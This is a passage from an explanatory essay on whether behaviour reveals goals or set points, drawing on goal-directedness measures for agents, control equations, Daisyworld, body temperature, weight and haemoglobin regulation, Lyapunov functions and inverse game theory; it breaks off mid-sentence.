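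A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely by accident as always getting it. They mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score means that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, and the observer has to check separately whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

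The observer usually doesn't know the utility function, so MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score of any function in a class, such as all functions of where the mouse ends up. They prove that this score can't always distinguish an end from the means to it. If a person's decisions affect whether they buy a house only through their bank balance, the person will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the balance as towards the house.

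Their experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner without stepping off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They first made the agent act at random increasingly often. When a tenth of its moves were random, the agent scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that a neural network could find. Both scores fell almost to zero as the moves became mostly random. The large gap between 2.4 and 26.1 may arise because the measure is based on a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

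In a second experiment, the agents acted optimally but the goal region grew from one square to four. Scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the task is easy, so success is weaker evidence of a goal, although the last score rose slightly. When the utility function was unknown, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behavior better. An observer who trusted the higher score would have ascribed to the agent a more specific goal than its designers had rewarded. For the single-square goal, the search found a score of only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, probably because such a search can miss the best function.

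### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to behavioural measures concern odd cases, such as a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. For this mouse, moving at random looks the same as taking the best route to the hole. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero to a system that can't affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how we set up the model.

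Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not later. We can make each goal more specific by adding another condition, and we would need precise definitions to separate them all. They also object to models with only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it thinks the other will do. The observer then has to assume some game between them, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

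They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit of cheese, and part of a goal can lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier that saw only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. But running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably reveal the difference at once, so this result doesn't show that the difference depends on the observer.

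Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework the observer brought to it. They think this follows from Dennett's own view, because several interpretations can each predict well in their own context, in which case none of them is the correct one.

The natural reply is that predictive gain is measurable once the observer fixes the class of models. Anyone who uses the same tables and the same four balloons will get 18.2 and 11.3 for the direct trip, and anyone who scores the first mouse for cheese will get 0.19. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and passengers can still measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating these measures as useful tools, as long as users state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases.

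Anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal, because the choice of class can decide the verdict, as it did for the triangle that changed balloons. In an even plainer case, from MacDermott and colleagues, the utility function can depend on the system's own actions. Every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation then gets the highest possible score, because some function rewards exactly what it does. They avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as positions on the grid, but leaving out the variable that the system pursues can make the score misleadingly low.

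Testing descriptions in new situations limits which ones the observer can choose. A function that rewards exactly the turns a mouse has made fits the record perfectly but predicts nothing about a new maze, whereas "it wants cheese" does make a prediction. Observers who began with different classes can compare them on behaviour that neither used. They can also test whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things by offering it a block of wood painted yellow, but they have to think of that distinction first. Such tests don't help with the governor near equilibrium, because the mechanical description and the one with expectations lead to the same equation there, so no measurement could favour either.

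## Can behaviour distinguish a target from a balance of forces?

The difficulty with Watt's governor is quite general, because the simplest system with a stored target and the simplest balance of opposing processes obey the same equation. Suppose a system compares a variable x with a target r and pushes x towards it with strength k, while the surroundings add a disturbance d:

dx/dt = k(r − x) + d

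Another system has no target. It gains x at a constant rate a and loses a fixed fraction b of whatever it has:

dx/dt = a − bx + d

Multiplying out the target equation gives kr − kx + d, which is identical to the balance equation if k = b and r = a/b. For example, a system with a target of 10 and a strength of 1 behaves the same as one with a supply of 10 and a loss rate of 1. In both, x settles at 10, recovers from a push at the same speed, and goes to 12 under a constant disturbance of 2. No choice of d can distinguish the two systems, so the disturbances in Powers's test for the controlled variable can't either. The population of the country that settled at ten million changes exactly as it would if a government had chosen that figure and made up a tenth of the shortfall each decade.

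### Changing the loss rate

An experimenter can get further by changing a part of the system instead of adding a disturbance. In the plain balance with a = 10, doubling b from 1 to 2 moves x from 10 to 5. Now add a proportional controller, which pushes in proportion to the error, with a target of 10 and a gain of 9:

dx/dt = 10 − bx + 9(10 − x)

This system also settles at 10 when b is 1, but doubling b lowers x only to about 9.09. With a gain of 99, x would fall only to about 9.90. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* derives the same effect for an electronic amplifier. With strong feedback, the output depends almost entirely on the feedback resistors rather than the amplifier.

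An integral controller, like the integrator that would have held the room at exactly 20, does better still. It adds a correction z:

dx/dt = 10 − bx + z

dz/dt = 10 − x

After b doubles, x dips, z climbs from 0 to 10 to cover the extra loss, and x returns to exactly 10.

The results of 5, 9.09 and 10 do not fully distinguish the three systems, because the 9.09 is ambiguous. The equation with the proportional controller can also be written as dx/dt = 100 − (b + 9)x, which describes a balance between a supply of 100 and two separate losses. If someone doubles the size of one outlet in a lake with ten equal outlets, the level also falls from 10 to 9.09, although the lake has no controller. A small shift therefore shows only that the experimenter has changed a small part of whatever opposes change. To conclude that the rest is a controller, she has to know what the parts are.

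An exact return to 10 is much better evidence of a target, since the equilibrium of a plain balance always depends on b. Biologists call such a return *robust perfect adaptation*. *A cybergenetic framework for engineering intein-mediated integral feedback control systems* defines it as a controller bringing a variable to a prescribed level despite different starting conditions, uncertainties and constant disturbances. By the internal model principle, this requires an integral component, but nothing in the system has to look like a dial.

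### A set point made from two reaction rates

Corentin Briat, Ankit Gupta and Mustafa Khammash described a chemical integral controller in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* (2014). It consists of two kinds of molecule, E₁ and E₂. The cell makes E₂ at a constant rate μ, and makes E₁ at a rate θx, in proportion to the substance x that it is regulating. When the two kinds meet, they bind and put each other out of action. Any E₂ that remains speeds up the supply of x. If η is how readily they bind, the amounts change as follows:

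dE₁/dt = θx − ηE₁E₂

dE₂/dt = μ − ηE₁E₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the binding term and leaves

d(E₂ − E₁)/dt = μ − θx

Once everything has settled, x must equal μ/θ, a ratio that does not depend on how fast the cell makes or loses x. If the loss of x doubles, x falls, the cell makes less E₁, the surplus of E₂ grows, and the supply of x increases until x is back at μ/θ. *Kinetics and mechanisms of catalyzed dual-E (antithetic) controllers* identifies the difference between the amounts of E₁ and E₂ as the accumulated error, so this difference plays the same role as z. *Homeostatic controllers compensating for growth and perturbations* works through an example in which the two rate constants have a ratio of 2 and the regulated substance settles at 2.

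Real cells lose this precision because they grow, which dilutes both molecules. *CoRa*, a method for quantifying feedback, shows that dilution is enough to prevent perfect adaptation. In the running example, if the correction z leaked away at 2 per cent per unit of time, x would fall to 9.81 when the loss doubled. The arrangement also can't remove x, only add it. *Structural identifiability of biomolecular controller motifs with and without flow measurements* lists eight versions, some of which control the inflow of a substance and others its outflow.

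Two controllers that can each pull a variable in only one direction can together correct it in both. Physiologists call this rein control, because a rein can pull a horse's head but not push it. *Structural Stability Properties of Antithetic Integral (Rein) Control with Output Inhibition* (2022) links rein control to antithetic integral control in its title. The best-known illustration of rein control is Daisyworld, an imaginary planet.

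In 1983, Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published Daisyworld, a model of a planet where black and white daisies compete for bare ground under a slowly brightening sun. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 degrees Celsius. Black daisies absorb more sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect more and cool theirs. When the sun is faint, only black daisies are warm enough to grow, so they spread and warm the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies gradually replace them.

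While black and white daisies both survive, they must grow equally fast, because they die at the same rate and share the same ground. The black patches must therefore be as far above 22.5 degrees as the white ones are below it. In the standard version the two kinds of patch differ by 10 degrees, so the black patches stay at 27.5 and the white ones at 17.5 however bright the sun is. The planet's average temperature, which no daisy measures, even falls slightly as the sun brightens, because white daisies cover more of the ground.

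Whether μ/θ or 22.5 degrees counts as a stored set point depends on what "stored" means. Both pass the test of changing the supposed set point and checking that the system resists disturbances from the new value. If the cell makes E₂ twice as fast, x settles at twice its old level and resists changes from there. If the daisies grew best at 25 degrees, the planet would stay near 25. No molecule in the cell stands for the target alone, because θ matters as much as μ, but this objection would also apply to an ordinary thermostat, which keeps the room too cold if its sensor reads too high.

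The value 10 in the plain balance is also a ratio of two rates, a/b, so being a ratio can't distinguish the two cases. The difference is that b belongs to a process that a disturbance can change, whereas μ and θ play no direct part in making or losing x. We can reasonably call a value a stored set point to the extent that what fixes it is separate from what disturbs the variable. This separation is incomplete in a growing cell. Daisyworld also has a stored set point by this criterion, because sunlight doesn't alter the temperature at which daisies grow best. Anyone who still denies that the planet has a goal probably also requires that something selected the daisies for keeping it cool.

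### Body temperature and fever

The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argues that the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, does not contain a thermostat, although most textbooks describe body temperature in terms of one. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* quotes his account, in which shivering, sweating and the other responses belong to independent loops, each with its own sensors and output. The loops need no shared calculation. They work together only because they all respond to body temperature and affect it, and the temperature settles where they balance. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors*, a review from September 2026, also finds the idea of a thermostat unhelpful, partly because different parts of the body have different temperatures.

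In *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, Fitzgerald and Bean (2018) imagine a house whose radiator has four elements, which come on below 22, 20, 18 and 16 degrees. On an ordinary day the house stays at 21 with one element on. In colder weather a second element comes on, and the house may settle at 19, with no signal to bring it back to 21. Fitzgerald and Bean argue that the house has no goal temperature, because its temperature results from the weather, the walls and the heater together.

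They add that a real body would respond smoothly instead of in steps, so nobody could mistake the system for several thermostats. But smoothing the steps makes the heat rise in proportion to how far the house is below about 23 degrees, which is Hammel's equation for a set point with a low gain. The example therefore shows weak control rather than the absence of a target. The remaining objection to a thermostat in the brain is a claim about its parts, that the body has several thresholds that can move separately where a thermostat has one number.

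Defenders of the set point cite fever as evidence. *Effects of prostaglandin E2 on the electrical properties of thermally classified neurons* attributes the set point to neurons at the front of the hypothalamus, about 30 per cent of which fire faster when they are warmer. During an infection, the brain produces prostaglandin E2, which acts on these neurons. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, a teaching model from August 2026, describes the effect as a rise in the target from 37 to 39 degrees. At 37 degrees, the blood vessels in the patient's skin now narrow, and the patient shivers and looks for blankets until their temperature reaches 39.

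This is good evidence that the body defends a different value. Someone who overheats during a long run also reaches 39 degrees, but sweats and looks for shade. But fever doesn't show that the body stores the value as a single number. According to the 2026 review, warm-sensitive neurons normally hold back shivering and other ways of producing heat. If prostaglandin inhibits those neurons, several loops could start to act at higher temperatures, and the temperature at which they balance would rise without any central target. To decide between the accounts, an experimenter would have to measure the temperatures at which shivering, sweating and the narrowing of blood vessels begin, before and during a fever. If the body stores one number, these temperatures should all rise by the same amount. If some rise and others stay where they were, the loops are at least partly independent.

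Fever is also an example of *allostasis*, in which the body changes what it defends in anticipation of a need instead of waiting for an error. In the 2026 teaching model, prediction is a level above feedback, and fever reflects a prediction that a warmer body will fight the infection better. *Generic model for biological regulation* lists this kind of anticipatory regulation among many attempts to reconcile homeostasis with the data. Allostasis complicates the inference from behaviour because a raised temperature or blood pressure may be a failure of control or successful control around a new target, and the level alone doesn't show which. One can test whether the body is defending a higher temperature by cooling the patient slightly and seeing whether shivering starts. Without such a test, explaining every unexpected level as a new target makes the theory impossible to refute.

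### Body weight

*Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) compares three physiological models of body weight regulation. In the set point model, fat tissue releases the hormone leptin in proportion to its mass, and the brain compares this signal with a target and adjusts hunger and energy use to close the gap. The settling point model involves no such comparison. If someone eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 for every kilogram of body weight, they will settle at 80 kilograms. If they then eat 2,550 a day, they will settle at 85, because a heavier body burns more. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a lake that rises after more rain until the outflow matches the inflow.

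The dual intervention point model combines the two. The body resists weight change only at a lower limit, which protects against starvation, and at an upper limit, which reduced our ancestors' risk from predators. Between these limits, weight settles at a level that depends on circumstances.

| | Set point | Settling point | Dual intervention point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfeeding | Hunger falls and energy use rises; weight returns afterwards | Weight rises until energy use matches intake, and returns if the old diet does | Little resistance below the upper limit |
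| Dieting | Hunger grows and energy use falls; weight returns afterwards | Weight levels off and stays lower as long as intake does | Strong resistance only near the lower limit |
| Richer food for everyone | Little lasting gain unless the set points move | Average weight rises | People gain weight within their limits |

Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Rats on a high-fat, high-sugar diet overeat and gain weight, but their weight returns to that of other rats once they go back to ordinary food. Müller and colleagues report that researchers take this as evidence for a set point. People who switch to a low-fat diet lose weight, then regain it when they resume their normal diet. Keijer and colleagues count this as evidence for a settling point. But any stable system would return to its old equilibrium when its old conditions were restored, as happened in both cases.

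Weight regain after ordinary dieting has the same weakness as evidence. Keijer and colleagues cite a comparison of four programmes in which people had lost 8 to 11 kilograms after six months but were on average only 1.7 kilograms below their starting weight after two and a half years. Either a set point or a gradual return to old eating habits would explain this.

The worldwide rise in obesity is harder to reconcile with a fixed set point. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* (Szekeres, Szabados and Pálfi, 2025) describes evidence that prolonged overeating can move the set point upwards. That may be true, but a set point that moves with people's weight predicts nothing unless they also defend the new weight. Inheritance also does little to distinguish a set point from a balance of forces. In the overfeeding experiments on identical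 twins that Müller and colleagues review, weight gain varied three to six times as much between pairs as within them. Genes could produce this by fixing a set point or by affecting how much energy a body burns per kilogram.

A better test is whether people overeat after losing weight. Suppose someone who weighed 80 kilograms has lost 10 and is now free to eat as before. If weight merely settles, their intake should return to its earlier 2,400 kilocalories a day, and they will slowly regain the weight. If the body defends 80 kilograms, they should eat more than 2,400 until the weight is back.

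The same reasoning applies to weight regain after people stop taking drugs such as semaglutide, which reduces appetite. In a trial extension from 2022, participants regained about two-thirds of the lost weight in the year after they stopped. The regain itself doesn't discriminate between the models, because stopping the drug removed what had lowered intake. Its speed could be more informative. About three-quarters of lost weight is fat, so with the energy densities that Müller and colleagues give, each kilogram lost represents about 7,500 kilocalories. At 30 kilocalories per kilogram per day, plain settling would restore 77 per cent of the loss in a year, whereas a strong defence would restore nearly all of it within months. The observed speed is closer to plain settling, but keeping some new habits would also slow the regain.

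The diabetes drug canagliflozin allows a more direct test, because it makes people lose glucose, and so calories, in their urine without noticing, while leaving appetite free to respond. David Polidori, Kevin Hall and colleagues estimated in 2016 that patients taking it ate about 100 kilocalories a day above their old intake for every kilogram they had lost. Eating therefore does respond to lost weight, which the simplest settling point model leaves out. But a weak target and a steep balance could both produce a response proportional to the loss, so the study measures the strength of the feedback without showing whether the body stores a target weight.

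Measurement error limits the studies that could better distinguish a target from a balance of forces. Müller and colleagues describe a closely supervised experiment in which two ways of calculating people's energy balance differed by 800 to 1,000 kilocalories a day. An error of that size would hide most of the responses the models predict. Müller and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed framework for how the human body controls its weight, and suspect that any control concerns energy use more than weight.

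### Haemoglobin and the comparison between people

Differences between people might distinguish a target from a balance of forces if one body's responses can't. Fitzgerald, Grote Beverborg and colleagues applied this idea to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, in *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* (2019). Within one person, a fall in haemoglobin makes the kidneys release more erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce more red cells.

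Between people, a set point should reverse this relationship. Suppose healthy people have different set points for haemoglobin and their bodies reach them. Maintaining a higher set point takes more erythropoietin, so across the population, people with more haemoglobin should have more of the hormone. If haemoglobin is only a balance of forces, the correlation can be positive or negative. It will be negative if people differ mainly in how readily their marrow makes red cells, because those with sluggish marrow will have less haemoglobin and release more erythropoietin in response.

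Fitzgerald and Bean illustrate the argument with two towns. In one, people set their thermostats to suit their own comfort, so the warmer houses use more energy. In the other, every house has the radiator with four elements. The leaky houses there are colder, and they use more energy because more elements are on.

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2018 and found 12 correlations in 11 papers. Only one was positive, a negligible and non-significant 0.015 among 100 female blood donors. Among 100 male donors, the correlation was −0.289. Several of the papers included anaemic patients, whose inclusion alone could produce a negative correlation, so the team also re-analysed a large study of the general population using only people with normal haemoglobin. The correlations were −0.084 in 2,417 men and −0.117 in 2,592 women, both small but very unlikely to be due to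 chance. Combining the suitable studies gave a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.127 to −0.075.

They also checked whether undetected illness could explain the result. When they excluded people with various medical conditions, the correlation was −0.067 in men and −0.123 in women. When they also raised the lower limit for haemoglobin to 14.5 grams per decilitre in men and 13 in women, the correlations were −0.048 and −0.072, and neither was statistically significant. Mild anaemia may therefore account for part of the negative correlation, although smaller samples and a narrower range would also weaken it. None of these checks produced the positive correlation that the set point model requires.

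The result agrees with Fitzgerald and Bean's earlier work on calcium and glucose, where all ten correlations had the opposite sign to the one set points imply. For example, insulin lowers blood glucose, so people with low glucose set points should have high insulin. But in the largest study, of healthy children, glucose and insulin were positively correlated (0.39 in boys and 0.42 in girls). Fitzgerald and Bean mention that other researchers have found correlations compatible with set points for cortisol and some reproductive hormones, but they exclude these systems because the levels spike too much to count as homeostatic. Even a correlation with the sign that set points imply would not have shown that set points exist, since a balance of forces allows either sign.

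The inference assumes that people's set points are independent of how their marrow responds, and that a healthy person's haemoglobin is at its set point. Fitzgerald and Bean write that without the second assumption the whole concept "becomes meaningless", but the room with the thermostat suggests that a system can have a set point without settling at it. With the outside air at 5 degrees, the room stays at 20 and uses 1,500 watts. If the same thermostat, still set to 20, is moved to a room that loses heat twice as fast, that room settles at 18.6 degrees and uses about 2,730 watts. The colder room uses more energy, as in the town without thermostats, although both rooms have the same stored target.

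We can work out when weak control in the body would have the same effect. Let the hormone level be e = g(r − h), where r is the set point, h the haemoglobin level and g the strength of the response. Let haemoglobin be h = me, where m is the responsiveness of the marrow. Then

h = Gr/(1 + G) and e = gr/(1 + G), with G = mg

Here G is the size of the loop gain. Raising r raises both h and e, but raising m raises h and lowers e. If r and m vary independently and not too widely, the correlation between h and e is negative whenever the percentage variation in m is more than (1 + G)/√G times that in r. For a gain of 9, that factor is 3.3. At that gain, if set points varied by 6 per cent between people and marrow responsiveness by 24 per cent, the correlation would be about −0.11, close to the figures for men and women. With a gain of 99, the same variation would give a correlation of about +0.21.

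The haemoglobin study is therefore strong evidence against individual set points that the body reaches almost exactly, but not against set points that the body defends weakly and that differ less between people than their marrow does. It is unclear whether the weaker claim is worth arguing for, because the same equation describes a weakly defended set point and a balance of forces.

Later research is relevant to both parts of this explanation. According to *Current research on the HIF-2α-EPO–Hb axis in hypoxic environments*, a 2026 review, erythropoietin rises clearly with falling haemoglobin only below 10 grams per decilitre, well under the range Fitzgerald and colleagues studied, so control in healthy people may be weak. Dor and Alon (2026), in *A minimal mathematical model of red blood cell homeostasis in anemia*, model the system with four equations and no stored level of haemoglobin.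 The marrow cells that respond to erythropoietin also remove it from the blood, so a small marrow makes few red cells and clears little hormone. In the model, reducing the marrow's capacity to a seventh reproduces the low haemoglobin and very high erythropoietin of patients with aplastic anaemia. Milder differences in marrow capacity between healthy people would push the correlation in the direction Fitzgerald and colleagues found.

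Dor and Alon's model also recovers from the loss of half a litre of blood. It regains 80 per cent of the lost haemoglobin in 37.5 days, compared with about 31 days in real donors who took iron. So recovery after a blood donation is not evidence of a stored target.

Some researchers use the term "set point" in a weaker sense. *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* uses it for blood counts that stay nearly constant in each healthy adult for decades. Modiz and Körner (2024) apply it to each person's thyroid hormone equilibrium in *Model-based conceptualization of thyroid hormone equilibrium via set point and stability behavior*. In this sense every stable balance has a set point, so the 2019 study is not an objection to using the term this way.

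Haemolytic anaemia, in which red cells die early, is close to an experiment that changes the loss rate. Dor and Alon model it by shortening the life of a red cell from 120 days to 25, which makes the loss rate 4.8 times as high. If production stayed the same, a haemoglobin level of 15 grams per decilitre would fall to about 3. An integral controller would bring it back to 15, which should be possible because the marrow can raise its output up to eightfold. In the studies they collected, patients averaged between 7.8 and 10.3. This looks like a proportional response, but people whose marrow fully replaces the lost cells aren't anaemic and would not appear in those studies. A fairer test would follow everyone whose red cells die early, including those who feel well, and count how many keep their earlier haemoglobin level.

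## What can be inferred when a system has several equilibria?

The tests on body weight and haemoglobin mostly assumed that a body has one resting level. Many systems have several, and where such a system settles depends partly on where it starts. A simple example is

dx/dt = x − x³ + 0.2

The rate of change is zero when x is about 1.09, −0.21 or −0.88. On either side of −0.21, x moves away from it, so this value divides two basins of attraction. If x starts above −0.21 it goes to 1.09, and if it starts below, it goes to −0.88.

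Now take the function

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − 0.2x

The slope of V is the rate of change of x with the sign reversed, so x always moves downhill on V, and V is a Lyapunov function. A graph of V looks like the dish with two hollows. V is about −0.46 at the bottom of the right-hand hollow, where x is 1.09, and about −0.06 at the bottom of the left-hand one, where x is −0.88. If x starts at −0.5, it ends at −0.88, because it would have to move uphill to the ridge at −0.21 before it could reach 1.09. Someone who thought that the system aims to make V as small as possible would wrongly expect it to end at 1.09.

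The resting place can also depend on how conditions have changed. Suppose an experimenter finds the system at −0.88 and slowly raises the constant from 0.2. The resting value rises to about −0.58. When the constant passes 0.385, the left-hand hollow disappears and x moves to about 1.15. If she then lowers the constant to 0.2 again, x goes to 1.09 rather than returning to −0.88. It stays in the right-hand hollow until the constant falls below −0.385. This dependence on past conditions is called *hysteresis*. Shallow lakes can show it too. Fertiliser turns a clear lake murky, and the water often stays murky until nutrients fall well below the level at which it turned. Someone who saw only the murky lake, or only x at 1.09, would learn something about the system's past but could easily mistake it for what the system tends towards under present conditions.

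### Why depth is not preference

The system's behaviour doesn't determine how deep the hollows in V are, so we can't infer that the system prefers 1.09 to −0.88 just because V is lower there. Measured from the top of the ridge, the right-hand hollow is 0.48 deep and the left-hand one 0.08. If we stretch the left-hand hollow downwards by a factor of ten and leave the other alone, the left-hand one becomes the deeper of the two, at 0.82. The system still moves exactly as before, and the new function still joins smoothly at the ridge and falls along every trajectory.

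As with the country that settled at ten million, any function that falls along the trajectories fits the system's behaviour equally well. Without noise, no trajectory crosses the ridge between the two hollows, so we cannot infer from that behaviour which equilibrium the system prefers.

Random knocks supply a comparison, because they sometimes carry the system over the ridge. If they have the same strength σ everywhere, the long-run probability density at x is proportional to

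exp(−2V(x)/σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the density at 1.09 is about 24 times the density at −0.88, and the system spends about 95 per cent of its time to the right of the ridge. An observer who knows that the noise has this form can recover V from a long record, up to a constant.

The time a system spends in each state shows which hollow is deeper only if we know the form of the noise. If σ² were ten times as large on the right of the ridge as on the left, the noise would keep throwing the system out of the deeper hollow on the right, and it would spend most of its time on the left, even though the rule of change without noise would be the same. Even with uniform noise, the comparison shows only how easily the system enters and leaves each state. It doesn't show that the system prefers the state where it spends the most time, just as the time prisoners spend in their cells doesn't show that they like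 being there.

### Why "it minimises something" is nearly empty

In the 1970s the mathematician Charles Conley proved that Lyapunov functions exist far more widely than these examples suggest. His theorem covers any system that changes continuously and whose states stay within a closed and bounded region. A state is recurrent in Conley's sense if the system can return to it with the help of nudges along the way, however small we require the nudges to be. Recurrent states that can reach one another in this way form a group. Every such system has a continuous function that stays constant within each group and falls along every other trajectory.

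So "it minimises something" is true of practically every system an observer is likely to meet, and it rules out almost nothing. The theorem applies even to the marble that swings forever without friction. All the marble's states are recurrent and belong to one group, so the function it "minimises" is constant. A claim about an objective is informative only if it specifies a particular quantity, and many different quantities are usually consistent with the trajectories alone.

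Cycles limit the choice of Lyapunov function, because the function must have the same value at every point of a cycle. For a pendulum clock, it can measure how far the pendulum is from its usual swing, but it can't rank one point of that swing above another. If it fell anywhere along the swing, it would have to rise somewhere else before the pendulum got back to where it began, and a Lyapunov function never rises as the system moves.

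Living populations can cycle as well. In 1996 the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a Californian lizard whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak matings in orange territories, and blue males protect their mates from yellow ones. Each colour spreads when the colour it beats is common, so the most common colour changes in a regular order over several years. A biologist who saw only a year when blue was spreading might think the population was heading for an all-blue equilibrium.

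### A single resting place that isn't the best one

Even if a system has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium may not be the best state available to it. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave one reason, proposing that animals and people *meliorate*, meaning they shift towards whichever option is currently more rewarding and ignore how the shift changes the options' rewards.

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of her recent choices that went to A. A pays 8 − 6x and B pays 6 − 6x. Since A always pays 2 more, she moves towards A until x = 1, where she gets 2 each time. If she always chose B, she would get 6 each time. Her average return is

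x(8 − 6x) + (1 − x)(6 − 6x) = 6 − 4x

so every step towards the better-paying option makes her worse off. The reason is easiest to see if x covers her last ten choices. Choosing A once instead of B brings her 2 more immediately, but it raises x by a tenth for the next ten choices. That costs her 0.6 each time, or 6 altogether.

Her average return falls along every trajectory, so it is a Lyapunov function for her behaviour. If a system's objective were whatever it minimises, she would be trying to earn as little as possible.

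Pigeons seem to behave in this way. In 1981 William Vaughan gave pigeons two keys to peck and made the rate of food from each key depend on how the bird had recently divided its time between them. The birds shifted towards the key with the higher current rate, even when this reduced the total food they got. Herrnstein, Vaughan and two economists reported in 1993 that many people who played a similar game for money also settled closer to the meliorating equilibrium than to the best one. But in experiments that Todd Gureckis and Bradley Love published in 2009, participants earned more when the screen showed a cue to the state that their recent choices had produced.

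The cue didn't change the rewards for each option, and presumably didn't change what people wanted. So they had settled for lower rewards partly because they couldn't see the effect of their own choices. For the pigeons, at least two objectives remain possible. They may want as much food as they can get but fail to see how their choices affect the supply, or they may respond only to the current rate. An experimenter could give them a coloured light that tracks their recent choices. If the birds then moved to the better division of time, that would support the idea that they want more food overall. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might not have learned what the light meant.

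### What a convention reveals

In melioration, a person's earlier choices reduce her later rewards, whereas in a game each player's rewards also depend on what other people choose. Game theorists predict that players will settle into a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice.

British drivers keep to the left, and each has good reason to do so while the others do. This doesn't reveal a preference for the left, because everyone keeping right would also be a Nash equilibrium. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use a collision-avoidance game with two equilibria of this kind to show why players have to coordinate. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected a change from driving on the left to driving on the right. Sweden changed over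 anyway in September 1967, and Swedes have driven on the right ever since. Inferring their preferences from the traffic would lead us to conclude that those preferences reversed overnight.

*Inverse game theory* tries to infer players' payoffs from the equilibrium they play. Without further assumptions, the equilibrium barely constrains those payoffs. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that if every outcome pays every player zero, any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. All-zero payoffs are the counterpart of the flat Lyapunov function. A single agent's behaviour has a similar ambiguity, but games add another, because a player's payoffs are also defined for choices that other players never make in equilibrium.

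*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the stag hunt to show how much this leaves open. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If we see both hunt stag, we can infer only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The table gives one hunter's payoffs in three games that fit this observation: an ordinary stag hunt, with numbers chosen for illustration, and two games that Freihaut and Ramponi construct.

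| | Both hunt stag | Stag while the other hunts hare | Hare while the other hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Both stag; both hare |
| First alternative | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Both stag |
| Second alternative | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | Both stag; one of each |

The differences matter as soon as something changes. If one hunter gives up on stags, the other will give up too under the ordinary payoffs, but will go on hunting stag alone under both alternatives.

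### How economists deal with several equilibria

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to estimate firms' profits from the firms' decisions to enter a market. Suppose there are 100 towns and two shops, and a candidate set of profits under which every town can support exactly one shop. In 30 towns only shop 1 could make money, in 20 only shop 2 could, and in the remaining 50 either could if the other stayed out. Those 50 towns each have two equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one will occur.

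One solution is to ignore which shop enters. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss noticed around 1990 that in games like this the number of firms is the same in every equilibrium, so they used only the number. Another solution is to accept a range of predictions. Under the candidate profits, shop 1 will be alone in between 30 and 80 towns. The economist keeps the candidate if the data show 60 such towns and rejects it if they show 85, and then reports every candidate that wasn't rejected. This approach is called *partial identification*, and Elie Tamer applied it to games with several equilibria in 2003.

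A researcher who wants a single answer can add a selection rule. She might assume that in the 50 disputed towns the shop with the lower costs always arrives first. If that gives 25 of them to shop 1, the candidate predicts 55 towns instead of a range, and an exact count of 60 would rule it out. The extra precision comes entirely from the rule, so if the rule is wrong, she may reject the true profits.

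*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) applies partial identification to two-player games with unknown payoffs, and works out how many observations a learner needs to estimate the set of payoffs consistent with the players' behaviour. The problem is underdetermined even if the learner knows that behaviour exactly, so more data make the estimate of the set more accurate but do not reduce the set to a single point. The paper mentions several ways to narrow the set, such as choosing by maximum entropy, assuming that the game is symmetric, or picking a robust representative. These are selection rules too, and anyone who uses one has to justify it for the case at hand.

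### Learning from mistakes

Much recent work narrows the set by assuming that players make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced a version of equilibrium in which players choose better options more often but not always, and expect the same of one another. In its most common form,

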